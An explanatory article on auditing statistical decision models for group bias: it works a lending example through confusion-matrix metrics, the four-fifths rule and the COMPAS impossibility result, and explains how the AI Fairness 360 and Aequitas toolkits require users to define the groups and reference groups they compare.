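# Open-source fairness auditing toolkits and why they need to be told which groups to compare

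## What a bias audit measures

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or release on bail. A bias audit checks whether such a model treats groups of people differently, for instance whether, among applicants who would have repaid a loan, it rejects women more often than men. The calculations are mostly counting and division, and free software can now do them. The Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago released the Aequitas toolkit in May 2018 (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, *Aequitas*, 2018). IBM released AI Fairness 360 later that year (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, *AI Fairness 360*, 2018), and Google's What-If Tool also dates from 2018. These tools mostly report comparisons between groups, so someone has to choose the groups before the software can calculate most of its results.

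### From scores to decisions

Suppose a lender wants to test a new model before relying on it. It has records of 200 past applicants, 100 men and 100 women, who all received loans, so it knows who repaid. That true outcome is the *label*. The model gives each applicant a *score* between 0 and 1, which represents the probability of repayment. The lender then chooses a *threshold*, here 0.5, to turn scores into *decisions*. It approves applicants who score 0.5 or above and refuses the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model in this example gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.3.

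The auditor sorts people by a *protected attribute*, which is sex in this audit and is often race or age in others. A *group* is everyone in the data who shares a value of that attribute, so the women are one group and the men another. The auditor compares each group with a chosen *reference group*, in this case the men. AI Fairness 360 calls the reference group the privileged group.

The decision and the label place each applicant in one of the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix. "Positive" means approved for the decision and repaid for the label.

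| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid (true positives, TP) | 63 | 45 |
| Approved but did not repay (false positives, FP) | 7 | 5 |
| Refused but repaid (false negatives, FN) | 9 | 15 |
| Refused and did not repay (true negatives, TN) | 21 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The first and third rows add up to 72 men and 60 women who repaid. The shares who repaid, 72% and 60%, are the two groups' *base rates*, and the difference between them is important.

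Which outcome counts as positive is a convention, and it affects who is harmed by a false positive or a false negative. If a lender counts repayment as positive, a false negative hurts the applicant. In criminal justice, the positive outcome is usually a new arrest, so a false positive wrongly marks a person as dangerous.

### Rates inside one group

A *group metric* is a rate computed inside a single group. Five of them do most of the work in an audit.

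| Group metric | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 70/100 = 70% | 50/100 = 50% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 7/28 = 25% | 5/40 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 9/72 = 12.5% | 15/60 = 25% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP / (FP + TP) | 7/70 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | FN / (FN + TN) | 9/30 = 30% | 15/50 = 30% |

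The error rates have different denominators, which are easy to mix up. Fifteen women repaid although the model would have refused them. They make up 25% of the 60 women who repaid, which is the false negative rate, and 30% of the 50 women the model would have refused, which is the false omission rate. The false negative rate matters to a woman who is going to repay, and it is twice as high for women as for men. A loan officer reviewing the refused files would see no difference between the sexes, since 30% of the refused applicants of each sex repaid.

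All of these metrics except the selection rate need labels, which can be hard to get in practice. A lender that already uses its model to decide who gets a loan never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can still compute the false discovery rate, which concerns only approved applicants, but the other error rates need data like the invented records above, where everybody got a loan.

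### From rates to disparities

A *disparity* is the difference or ratio between a group's metric and the reference group's. In a *group audit*, the auditor names the groups before the check begins, then computes disparities between them. Bellamy and colleagues used four disparities in their experiments, and these recur throughout the literature. In the formulas below, TPR is the true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), which equals 1 minus the false negative rate. It is 87.5% for the men and 75% for the women.

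| Disparity | Formula | Value in the lending table | Value at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | selection rate (women) − selection rate (men) | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | selection rate (women) / selection rate (men) | 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR (women) − TPR (men) | 0.75 − 0.875 = −0.125 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | ½ × [(FPR (women) − FPR (men)) + (TPR (women) − TPR (men))] | ½ × [−0.125 − 0.125] = −0.125 | 0 |

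A negative difference or a ratio below 1 means the reference group does better. The last two values are the same only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

An auditor can usefully compute the two selection-based disparities from both the labels and the decisions. The statistical parity difference is 0.60 − 0.72 = −0.12 in the labels and −0.20 in the decisions. The women in these records repaid somewhat less often than the men, and the model would widen that gap.

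The average odds difference needs more care than the others. It counts a higher false positive rate as an advantage because more people who did not repay got a loan, but a loan somebody cannot repay may not be a benefit. It also averages the differences in true and false positive rates, which can cancel out. Suppose a model approves good payers in one group 10 percentage points less often than in the reference group, and bad payers 10 points more often. The model is worse at telling good payers from bad in that group, yet the average odds difference is zero. AI Fairness 360 includes a variant that averages the absolute values of the two differences, so they cannot cancel out.

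Differences and ratios can also give very different impressions of the same facts. If a lender approves 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 0.5.

### The four-fifths rule

None of these formulas specifies how large a disparity must be to cause concern. The best-known cut-off comes from American employment law. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly adopted rules for hiring tests, set out in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The codified text (EEOC, 2024) compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. If a group's rate is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest, federal enforcement agencies will generally regard the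 gap as evidence of "adverse impact". Women in the lending table, at 0.71, would fall below this cut-off if the table described a hiring test.

The provision, often treated as a strict cutoff, allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some applicants from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The lending table shows why the second exception exists. With 100 people in each group, a gap as large as 70% against 50% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the model favoured neither sex. With ten people in each group, seven approvals against five give the same ratio of 0.71, but a gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

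The ratio of approval rates can also be close to 1 when refusal rates differ widely. A lender that approves 99% of men and 97% of women passes with a ratio of 0.98, although it refuses women three times as often as men.

Fairness software applies the 80% figure well beyond its original use. Saleiro and colleagues let the user set a tolerance, τ (tau), and count a disparity as fair if it lies between τ and 1/τ. With τ = 0.8, the permitted range is 0.8 to 1.25, and it applies to ratios of error rates as well as selection rates. In the lending table, the ratios for women's false discovery and false omission rates are both 1.0 and pass, while the ratios for their false positive rate (0.5) and false negative rate (2.0) fail. The 1978 provision covers only selection rates in employment. It provides no authority for an 80% standard on false positives, or for any standard on loans, so an auditor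 who uses 0.8 in those cases is following a convention.

Even in employment law, the rule may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion against the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, the doctrine that an employer can be liable for unequal outcomes without intending to discriminate. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines, including those of 1978, adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The federal personnel office then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind its version as well. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027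 for it to take effect, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not repeal the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII itself, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims under them.

### The COMPAS dispute

These metrics became famous through an argument over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis calling it biased against Black defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) summarises both sides. ProPublica's main contention was that the score was more likely to wrongly mark Black defendants as higher-risk and white defendants as lower-risk. Later analysts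 objected to ProPublica's methods and pointed out that COMPAS was equally well *calibrated* for both groups, which means that among defendants given the same estimated risk, about the same share of Black and white defendants were arrested again. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, publicly defended it, and Bellamy and colleagues describe the exchange as fundamentally a disagreement over the right fairness metric.

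The same disagreement arises from the lending table, even though every number in it is correct. The model's scores are perfectly calibrated for both men and women. Of the people who scored 0.9, 63 of 70 men and 45 of 50 women repaid, or 90% of each group. Of those who scored 0.3, 9 of 30 men and 15 of 50 women repaid, or 30% of each group. The lender can truthfully claim that a score means the same thing for men and women, and a critic can truthfully reply that the model refuses creditworthy women at twice the rate of creditworthy men.

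### Why the metrics conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable. They set out three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- *Calibration within groups*: among the people in a group who receive a given score, the share who turn out positive equals that score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group.
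- *Balance for the negative class*: people who turn out negative have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal false negative and false positive rates from yes-or-no decisions to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

The lending table shows why. Calibration forces the scores in each group to add up to the number of people who repaid. For the men, 70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.3 = 72, and for the women, 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.3 = 60. Any score that goes to people who did not repay must therefore be missing from the people who did. Suppose that in some group *n* people repaid with an average score of *b*, and *m* people did not, with an average score of *a*. Then

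*m* × *a* = *n* × (1 − *b*), and so *a* / (1 − *b*) = *n* / *m*.

The right-hand side depends only on the base rate and is 72/28 for the men and 60/40 for the women. If both groups had the same averages *a* and *b*, as the balance conditions require, the left-hand side would be the same for both, so their base rates would have to be equal. The only exception is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, where the division is undefined and the model never makes a mistake. The averages in the table differ, as the theorem implies. Men who repaid have an average score of 0.825, and women who repaid have an average of 0.75. Among those who did not repay, the averages are 0.45 for men and 0.375 for women.

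Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data come close to one of the two special cases. Their proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) reached a closely related result for recidivism scores. Saleiro and colleagues summarize the common finding by saying that a calibrated score cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates when the groups' base rates differ.

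The lender could try to remove the disparity the critic objects to by approving, at random, half of the 50 women who scored 0.3. On average, this would lower the women's false negative rate from 25% to 12.5%, the same as the men's, and bring the equal opportunity difference to zero. But most of the 25 newly approved women would not repay, so the women's false discovery rate would rise from 10% to 30%, compared with 10% for the men, and their false positive rate would rise to about 56%, compared with 25% for the men. A model that better distinguished applicants who repay from those who don't would reduce this trade-off, but only a perfect model could eliminate it.

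The theorem does not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly make no recommendation. Saleiro and colleagues offer a rule of thumb based on what the decision does to people. They recommend checking the false discovery and false positive rates if an intervention is punitive or very expensive, and the false omission and false negative rates if it mainly helps people. This narrows the choice, but the two recommended metrics can still give different results. A loan is more or less a form of help, and in the lending table the false omission rates are equal while the women's false negative rate is double the men's.

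The toolkits of 2018 offered menus of metrics. The first release of AI Fairness 360 had more than 71 because, according to Bellamy and colleagues, no one metric is best in every context, so users have to choose based on their knowledge of the subject and their worldview. This choice is hard for users. When IBM's designers tested early mock-ups of a web demonstration, they asked people to pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one metric from a list of up to five. Even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming, so the designers reduced the opening choice to the dataset alone.

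## AI Fairness 360: privileged and unprivileged groups

AI Fairness 360 is an open-source Python library under the Apache licence, with a version for R. An auditor writes a short program that loads the records into a dataset object, computes metrics from it and optionally runs an algorithm to reduce a disparity. The auditor has to supply the groups at each step.

### Loading the data

The auditor has to describe the data, a table with one row per person, because raw data come in too many forms for the library to interpret alone. Most of this description goes into four arguments, named here as in AI Fairness 360's reference page *aif360.datasets.StandardDataset*.

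| Argument | What the auditor supplies | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| `label_name` | The column that holds the true outcome | repaid |
| `favorable_classes` | The outcomes that count as good for the person | yes |
| `protected_attribute_names` | The columns that hold protected attributes | sex |
| `privileged_classes` | The values in each of those columns that count as privileged | male |

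The library then removes every row with a missing value, turns categories into numbers and recodes the labels and protected attributes. A favourable label or a privileged value becomes 1, and anything else becomes 0. The dataset object stores the result and the column names.

This preparation can change an audit's result. The library removes any applicant who left a box blank, even if the box had nothing to do with sex or race, unless the auditor has told it to ignore that column. If refused women left more boxes blank than refused men did, the remaining data will make the model look more favorable to women than it is. The source code of AI Fairness 360 includes a warning that gives the number of rows removed, but it doesn't break that number down by group.

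The recoding also merges groups. If the auditor names race as the protected attribute and "White" as the privileged value, Black and Asian applicants both become 0. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 100 white applicants, 40% of 50 Black applicants and 80% of 50 Asian applicants. The merged group also has an approval rate of 60%, so the statistical parity difference is zero. Bellamy and colleagues compared white with non-white people in their own experiments on American census data and the COMPAS records. An auditor can keep the groups separate by giving each race a number before loading the data, because the library does not recode numeric columns when the auditor lists the privileged values.

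Bellamy and colleagues define a privileged value as one that marks a group with a historical, systematic advantage. Which group that is depends on a judgement about the society and setting, and it changes with the data. In their experiments, men are privileged in the income and credit data, but women are privileged in COMPAS, where the favourable outcome is not being arrested again.

A more basic class in the library does have a default. If the user names no privileged value, the highest number in the column counts as privileged, according to AI Fairness 360's *aif360.datasets.StructuredDataset*. If women are coded as 1 and men as 2, men are the privileged group by default, and if the codes are reversed, women are. In a column of ages, only people of the highest age in the data count as privileged. The default keeps the program running, but an auditor can't use it to identify who is at a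 disadvantage.

### Stating the groups for a metric

Although the dataset object already stores the privileged values, the metric classes take the groups again as two arguments, `privileged_groups` and `unprivileged_groups`. Each is a list of Python dictionaries, which are sets of named values. For a comparison by sex alone, with men coded as 1 and women as 0, the lists are `[{'sex': 1}]` and `[{'sex': 0}]`.

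A dictionary with two entries describes a subgroup because the library joins entries within a dictionary with AND. It joins separate dictionaries in a list with OR, according to AI Fairness 360's *aif360.metrics.utils.compute_boolean_conditioning_vector*. If women and people under 25 are both coded as 0, then `[{'sex': 0, 'age': 0}]` means women under 25, while `[{'sex': 0}, {'age': 0}]` means everyone who is a woman, under 25, or both. A misplaced pair of braces can therefore change the group a great deal without causing an error.

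To see how much the lists matter, split the 200 applicants in the lending table by age as well. Suppose the model approves 58 of 80 men aged 25 or over, 12 of 20 younger men, 46 of 80 women aged 25 or over and 4 of 20 younger women. The totals are still 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. An auditor could make any of these comparisons:

| Unprivileged group | Privileged group | Statistical parity difference |
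|---|---|---|
| Women: `[{'sex': 0}]` | Men: `[{'sex': 1}]` | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 |
| Under 25: `[{'age': 0}]` | 25 or over: `[{'age': 1}]` | 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25 |
| Women under 25: `[{'sex': 0, 'age': 0}]` | Men 25 or over: `[{'sex': 1, 'age': 1}]` | 0.20 − 0.725 = −0.525 |
| Women under 25: `[{'sex': 0, 'age': 0}]` | Everyone else: `[{'sex': 1}, {'sex': 0, 'age': 1}]` | 0.20 − 0.644 = −0.444 |

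The results in the last two rows differ because the same 20 women are compared with different reference groups. The comparison with older men also leaves out the younger men and the older women, who make up half the applicants.

The library checks whether the two groups overlap or leave anyone out, but not whether the "privileged" group really is better off. The program stops with an error if anyone fits both groups, but if some people fit neither, it only prints a warning and continues, as the toolkit code reproduced by Snyk, a software-security company, shows. An example in AI Fairness 360's *aif360.metrics*, the reference page for the metric classes, uses the German credit data with younger men as the privileged group and older men and all women as the unprivileged one. By the definitions of Bellamy and colleagues, older applicants are the privileged group in those data. The example is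 presumably there to show the syntax, but the program would run it and report a number.

If the auditor specifies no groups, the library can still compute the model's accuracy or error rates over everybody. Requesting the rate for one group produces an error message that the groups "must be provided", and a disparity requires two such rates. A few metrics don't need the two lists of groups. Some, such as *consistency*, compare individuals, and some versions of the *generalized entropy index* form every combination of the protected attributes in the dataset, using only columns that the user has named as protected.

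### Metrics on one dataset and on two

The library has separate classes for measuring outcomes and model errors. `BinaryLabelDatasetMetric` takes one dataset and reports the difference or ratio between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. Given the lending records with their true labels, it would return the repayment gap of −0.12 between women and men. An auditor can run it on training data before anyone has built a model.

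The class `ClassificationMetric` takes two datasets that describe the same people, one with the true labels and one with the model's predictions. It matches them person by person to fill in a confusion matrix for each group, from which it computes the false positive rate, the false negative rate and other measures. It also computes the statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio from the predictions. A smaller class, `SampleDistortionMetric`, measures how much an algorithm has changed each person's data.

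Bellamy and colleagues deliberately used the same kind of object for true labels and predictions, so that the output of one step can become the input of the next. As a result, an auditor can pass in the two datasets in the wrong order. The program then treats predictions as true labels and true labels as predictions, and the figure it prints as the false negative rate is really the false discovery rate. In the lending table, where men and women have equal false discovery rates, this mistake would make the program report no gap in false negative rates.

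The first release has 71 metrics, but the library builds many of them from a few rates. For example, it includes the false discovery rate itself, the difference in that rate between groups and the ratio between groups. It does the same for the false omission rate and several others.

### The German credit tutorial

IBM's introductory tutorial for AI Fairness 360 uses the German credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with a label of good or bad credit. It opens with the principle that a bias toolkit "needs to know the attribute or attributes" of interest. The tutorial chooses age, counts applicants of 25 or over as privileged, and drops the columns on sex and personal status. It then puts a random 70% of the applicants into a training set and defines the groups in two lines:

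```
privileged_groups = [{'age': 1}]
unprivileged_groups = [{'age': 0}]
```

The program prints a difference in favourable outcomes of −0.169905, which means that the share of applicants with good credit is about 17 percentage points lower among younger applicants than among older ones. This figure describes the labels in the training data, since the tutorial has not trained a model. A different random split or an age cut-off of 30 would generally give a different figure.

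Next the tutorial applies *reweighing*, a method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012. Reweighing leaves every applicant's record and label alone and gives each applicant a weight, which a learning algorithm can use to count some people more heavily than others. All weights start at 1. The new weight depends only on the person's group and label. In the documentation of its own fairness toolkit, the company Holistic AI gives the formula as the expected probability of that combination divided by the observed one. The expected probability is what the data would show if group and label were unrelated, so

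weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both.

Of the 200 applicants in the lending records, 132 repaid. If sex and repayment were unrelated, 66 of the 100 men and 66 of the 100 women would have repaid.

| | Expected number | Actual number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 66 | 72 | 0.917 |
| Men who did not repay | 34 | 28 | 1.214 |
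| Women who repaid | 66 | 60 | 1.100 |
| Women who did not repay | 34 | 40 | 0.850 |

Each of the 60 women who repaid now counts as 1.1 people, so together they count as 66. The 72 men who repaid also count as 66. After weighting, the repayment rate is 66% for both sexes, so the statistical parity difference is zero.

The tutorial prints 0.000000 after reweighing and calls the step very effective, but the formula guarantees that result on any data used to compute the weights, as long as each group contains both kinds of label. The zero confirms that the program did the arithmetic correctly, not that a model trained on the weighted data would treat younger applicants better. That test is in a longer notebook that the tutorial links to.

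Bellamy and colleagues give a slightly harder test on census data, where the favourable label is an income above $50,000 and the groups are women and men. They took the weights from the training data, where the difference was −0.1974, and applied them to people outside that data. The difference in this second set went from −0.2021 to −0.0119, so the weights carried over well, though not perfectly. The researchers also trained models with and without mitigation on 25 random splits of each dataset. In the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing improved the fairness metrics with little loss of accuracy. Results on COMPAS were more mixed. On German credit the uncertainty was much larger, as expected with only 300 people in the test portion, so a single run on those data, like the one in the tutorial, is weak evidence.

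Reweighing also does nothing for groups that the user has not named. If the groups are men and women, a woman of 22 who repaid gets the same weight as a woman of 50 who repaid. The method can't close a gap between younger and older women, because it doesn't use age.

### The other mitigation methods

Bellamy and colleagues describe the nine mitigation algorithms in the first release, including reweighing. Some change the training data, some change how the model learns, and some change the decisions of a finished model. All of them depend in some way on a protected attribute.

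| Stage | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reweighing | Weights each combination of group and label |
| Before training | Optimized preprocessing | Edits features and labels at random, within limits on group disparity and on how far any one person's data may move |
| Before training | Learning fair representations | Re-encodes the data so as to hide the protected attribute |
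| Before training | Disparate impact remover | Edits feature values but keeps the order of people within each group |
| During training | Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model against a second one that tries to guess the protected attribute from the predictions |
| During training | Prejudice remover | Adds a penalty for discrimination to the training objective |
| After training | Equalized odds post-processing | Changes some decisions at random to bring the groups' true and false positive rates together |
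| After training | Calibrated equalized odds post-processing | Pursues a similar aim with calibrated scores |
| After training | Reject option classification | Changes decisions near the threshold according to group |

AI Fairness 360's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.preprocessing.reweighing* shows that the reweighing class takes the same two lists as the metric classes. The three methods that run after training also take these lists, and the code in Snyk shows that they sort people with the same AND/OR function as the metrics.

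Reject option classification uses the lists to assign decisions to people who score near the threshold, where it assumes the model is least sure. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, this covers everyone who scores above 0.4 and up to 0.6. Those in the privileged group get the unfavourable decision, and those in the unprivileged group get the favourable one. If an auditor swaps the groups by mistake, the method denies loans to the people it was meant to help. In a metric, the same mistake only reverses the sign of a number, and a careful reader may notice. Bellamy and colleagues found that reject option classification improved fairness considerably on the census data but reduced accuracy a good deal, and they call it brittle.

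### The newer interface

The library now has a second interface, modelled on scikit-learn, a popular Python package for machine learning. According to AI Fairness 360's *Getting Started*, the new interface is preferred and will receive all future development. The developers warn that the two interfaces can give slightly different results, so auditors should record which one they used.

The newer interface requires less input. The auditor names the column in the `prot_attr` argument and, for metrics that compare two groups, the reference value in `priv_group`. A comparison by race might use `prot_attr='race'` and `priv_group='White'`, with no list of unprivileged groups. The interface's version of reweighing has no argument for a privileged group. It finds the groups in the chosen column and sets a weight for each combination of group and label, as AI Fairness 360's *aif360.sklearn.preprocessing.Reweighing*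 describes. Black and Asian applicants can therefore have separate weights without recoding, but the auditor still has to choose race as the column.

This interface also has functions called detectors, which look for disadvantaged subgroups. One of them, the bias scan, searches the recorded features without requiring the user to list groups. The newest detector, FACTS, examines subgroups using counterfactual explanations, which are changes to a person's data that would have turned a refusal into an approval. AI Fairness 360's *aif360.sklearn.detectors.FACTS* lists a protected attribute as a required input.

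### A plan to find the worst-affected ages and places

IBM's researchers knew from the start that one number for a whole group can leave out a lot. The first release included *explainers*, which print a metric as a sentence or as a structured file with its definition and ideal value. Bellamy and colleagues proposed a more ambitious explainer that would localise bias, that is, show where in the data a disparity is concentrated.

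Their design works in two ways. In the first, the program checks each value of the protected attribute and picks out those where the metric is unusually low or high compared with the whole group. With age in the German credit data, it would pick out ages 17 to 27 within the younger group and 43 to 58 within the older one. That younger group evidently extends past 25, the cut-off in IBM's own tutorial, so the two documents seem to have split the same data at different ages.

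The second way computes the disparity separately for each value of another feature. Bellamy and colleagues illustrate it with police stops in Connecticut, using race as the protected attribute and county as the feature. For each county, they divide the rate at which police searched Black and Hispanic people by the rate for white people. A search is an unwelcome outcome, so a higher ratio here is worse for the minority groups. The ratio was highest in Hartford County, so the program would flag that county.

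With this design, auditors would not have had to guess the right age band or county, though they would still have had to name age or race. It would also have needed a way to avoid mistaking chance for unfairness, because 1,000 applicants spread over many ages leave few people at each age, and some ages will look bad by luck alone.

In 2018, localisation was a feature that future releases "may include", and it seems never to have shipped in that form. The current README of AI Fairness 360 lists 15 mitigation algorithms and several families of metrics, including the bias scan, but no localising explainer. The highlights of the two 2024 releases don't include one either. AI Fairness 360's *AIF360 v0.6.0 Release Notes* (2024) lists two new families of algorithms and a new metric, and its *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes* (2024) lists FACTS. An auditor can still produce the Connecticut analysis by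 computing the disparity separately for each county.

### The web demonstration

IBM also built a website where people could try the toolkit without writing code. After the early mock-ups overwhelmed testers, Bellamy and colleagues concluded that people were not yet equipped to choose attributes and metrics. In the final version, a visitor picks one of three datasets and sees results for two protected attributes on five metrics. The visitor can then choose a mitigation algorithm and compare the results before and after applying it. The designers also coloured the range of values that count as fair, because they had learned from testers that this mattered.

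The program behind the simpler website still takes the protected attributes and the privileged and unprivileged groups as inputs, then trains a model and computes the metrics. At launch it accepted only the three built-in datasets, for which IBM could choose the groups in advance. An organisation with its own data has to make all the choices that the testers found too hard.

### Releases and maintenance

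IBM published the first version on 14 September 2018 and the newest, 0.6.1, on 8 April 2024, according to the release table in piwheels' *aif360*. In between, IBM handed the toolkit to a foundation for open-source AI projects, which announced it as an "incubation" project in September 2020 (LF AI (2020)). Version 0.6.1 was still the latest on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, in October 2026.

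The project has had little recent activity but has not been formally closed. In spring 2026, DepScope, a service that monitors software packages, recorded that the code repository had last changed on 13 November 2025 and had 219 open issues. The repository was not archived. The Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data* listing from March 2026 also includes the toolkit as one of the foundation's projects, with 389 contributors, and does not mark it as archived.

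The formulas for the group metrics are still current, but the software is dated. The README of AI Fairness 360 lists only Python 3.8 to 3.11. The developers recommend installing the toolkit in a separate environment because it needs specific versions of other packages, which may conflict with those already on a user's computer. The metrics work without the optional packages that some of the mitigation algorithms need, so a plain group audit is the easiest part of the toolkit to keep running.

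## Aequitas: every value of a column against a reference group

AI Fairness 360 compares two groups that the auditor defines. In Aequitas, the auditor supplies a column, such as race, and the software compares every group in it with one reference group. Its designers at the University of Chicago worked mainly on public programmes that can help or inspect only a limited number of people. In these programmes, a model scores everybody, and staff rank people by score and select the top *k*. An Aequitas audit examines which groups are selected and which groups the model's mistakes affect.

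### The input table

The auditor prepares one table with a row for each person. The columns below come from *Welcome to Aequitas*, a quick-start guide by Data Science for Social Good (DSSG), which hosts the code.

| Column | What it holds | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| `score` | The model's decision, or a score with a cut-off | 1 for approved, 0 for refused |
| `label_value` | The true outcome | 1 for repaid, 0 for not repaid |
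| One or more attribute columns | The categories to compare | `sex`, `age_cat` |

The second column is optional if the audit covers only selection rates. The guide also warns against using the model's training data if the audit will help to choose between models. Models usually make fewer mistakes on their training data than on new people, so the audit would understate their error rates.

The table contains nothing about how the model works, so *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German review, considers Aequitas suitable for outside auditors as well as developers. An outside auditor still depends on the organisation for the attribute columns. If a bank hands over a table with sex but not race, the audit can't cover race.

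The web application accepts only yes-or-no decisions. The command-line and Python versions also accept raw scores and let the user set several cut-offs at once, such as the top 1%, 5% and 10% in DSSG's configuration guide. An auditor can then see whether a disparity grows or shrinks as a programme expands.

The user also decides what the categories are. The walk-through in KDnuggets' *The Fast and Effective Way to Audit ML for Fairness* (2023) turns passengers' ages into "Adult" and "Child" before the audit starts. According to DSSG's earlier README, older versions of Aequitas split numeric columns into quartiles, so the boundaries depend on who is in the data. In the lending example, 40 of the 200 applicants are under 25, but the youngest quartile would contain 50 people. If the ten extra people were approved at the same rate as other older applicants, the quartile's approval rate would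 be 45%, compared with 40% for the under-25s alone, and the report would understate the problem. Version 1.0 requires categories in every attribute column, so the user has to choose the boundaries.

### From the table to a verdict

The tutorial notebook *08 Bias and Fairness* divides the work into three steps, each with its own Python class. `Group` sorts people by each attribute and computes the group metrics. `Bias` divides each group's metric by the reference group's, and `Fairness` checks whether the resulting ratio falls within the tolerance. In version 1.0, a single class called `Audit` covers these steps, and DSSG's current README shows an audit in three lines:

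```
from aequitas import Audit
audit = Audit(df)
audit.summary_plot(["tpr", "fpr", "pprev"])
```

Here `df` is the table, and the last line requests the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the selection rate. The code doesn't name any groups. The quick-start guide audits 7,214 COMPAS records with columns for race, sex and age band, and Aequitas finds six races, two sexes and three age bands by itself. An auditor who forgot that the data included Native Americans would still get a row for them.

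Aequitas doesn't combine columns, however. DSSG's *Aequitas API* describes the groups as "univariate", meaning each comes from one attribute. For the lending data, the report would have a row for women, with 50% approved, and a row for people under 25, with 40% approved. It would have no row for women under 25, although the model approves only 20% of them. To get one, the auditor has to add a column with values such as "woman under 25" before loading the table.

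The standard report makes six checks. Two of them have names that are easy to confuse with terms used elsewhere.

| Check in Aequitas | What it compares between groups |
|---|---|
| Equal Parity, also called Statistical Parity | Each group's share of all the people selected |
| Proportional Parity, also called Impact Parity | Selection rate |
| FPR, FNR, FDR and FOR Parity (four checks) | The four error rates |

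AI Fairness 360 uses "statistical parity" to mean equal selection rates, which Aequitas calls Proportional Parity. Equal Parity is stranger because it requires roughly as many people to be selected from a small group as from a large one. The COMPAS data include 18 Native American and 3,696 African-American defendants. Even if the model flagged all 18 Native Americans, the two groups could pass at a tolerance of 0.8 only if it flagged at most 22 African Americans.

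As DSSG's *Understanding Output* explains, the web and PDF reports call a model fair only if it passes every check, and an attribute fails if any one of its groups fails. With all six checks on, the reports will therefore call almost any model unfair if the data has groups of very different sizes. The overall verdict is more useful if the auditor first selects the checks that matter for the decision.

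Small groups cause a second problem, because a few unlucky cases can push their ratios outside the tolerance. The older Python version can test whether a disparity is statistically significant, by default at the 5% level. Its charts can also leave out groups below a minimum size. If the auditor sets this minimum to 5% of the COMPAS records, about 361 people, the charts become less sensitive to chance but omit the 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants, the groups with the least data.

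### Choosing the reference group

Aequitas offers three ways to choose the reference group for each attribute:

- *Predefined*: the user names it, for example white people for race.
- *Majority*: Aequitas takes the largest group. This is the default in the documentation.
- *Minimum metric*: Aequitas takes the group with the lowest value of the metric.

Saleiro and colleagues describe a historically favoured group as the traditional choice of reference, but the default can select a different one. African Americans are the largest racial group in the COMPAS data, so an auditor who accepts the default compares white defendants against Black defendants as the reference group. If Black defendants had twice the false positive rate of white defendants, the report would show a ratio of 0.5 beside the white group and mark it as failing. The arithmetic is correct, but a hurried reader could think white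 defendants were treated worse. The Python example in the older README avoids this by naming white people as the reference group.

The minimum-metric option can use a different reference group for every metric. In the lending table, women have the lower false positive rate and men have the lower false negative rate, so women would be the reference for the first and men for the second. This option works well for errors that hurt people, because every ratio is at least 1 and shows how much worse off a group is than the best-treated one. It works backwards for approvals, because women have the lower approval rate and would be the reference, so men would get a ratio of 70/50 = 1.4 and fail the check.

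The usual setting of the tolerance, τ, accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25. This setting is 0.8 in the configuration file but 20% in the web application, which uses the difference between 0.8 and 1. Someone who mistakenly entered 80% in the web application would, by its formula, accept any ratio from 0.2 to 5.

Because the range treats a ratio and its inverse alike, swapping the two groups in a comparison never changes whether they pass. With three or more groups, the choice of reference can change the result, because Aequitas compares each group only with the reference group. Suppose one group's error rate is 0.8 times the reference group's and another's is 1.25 times. Both pass, although the second group's rate is 1.56 times the first's. The minimum-metric option avoids this problem, because the largest ratio it reports is always between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

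### The fairness tree

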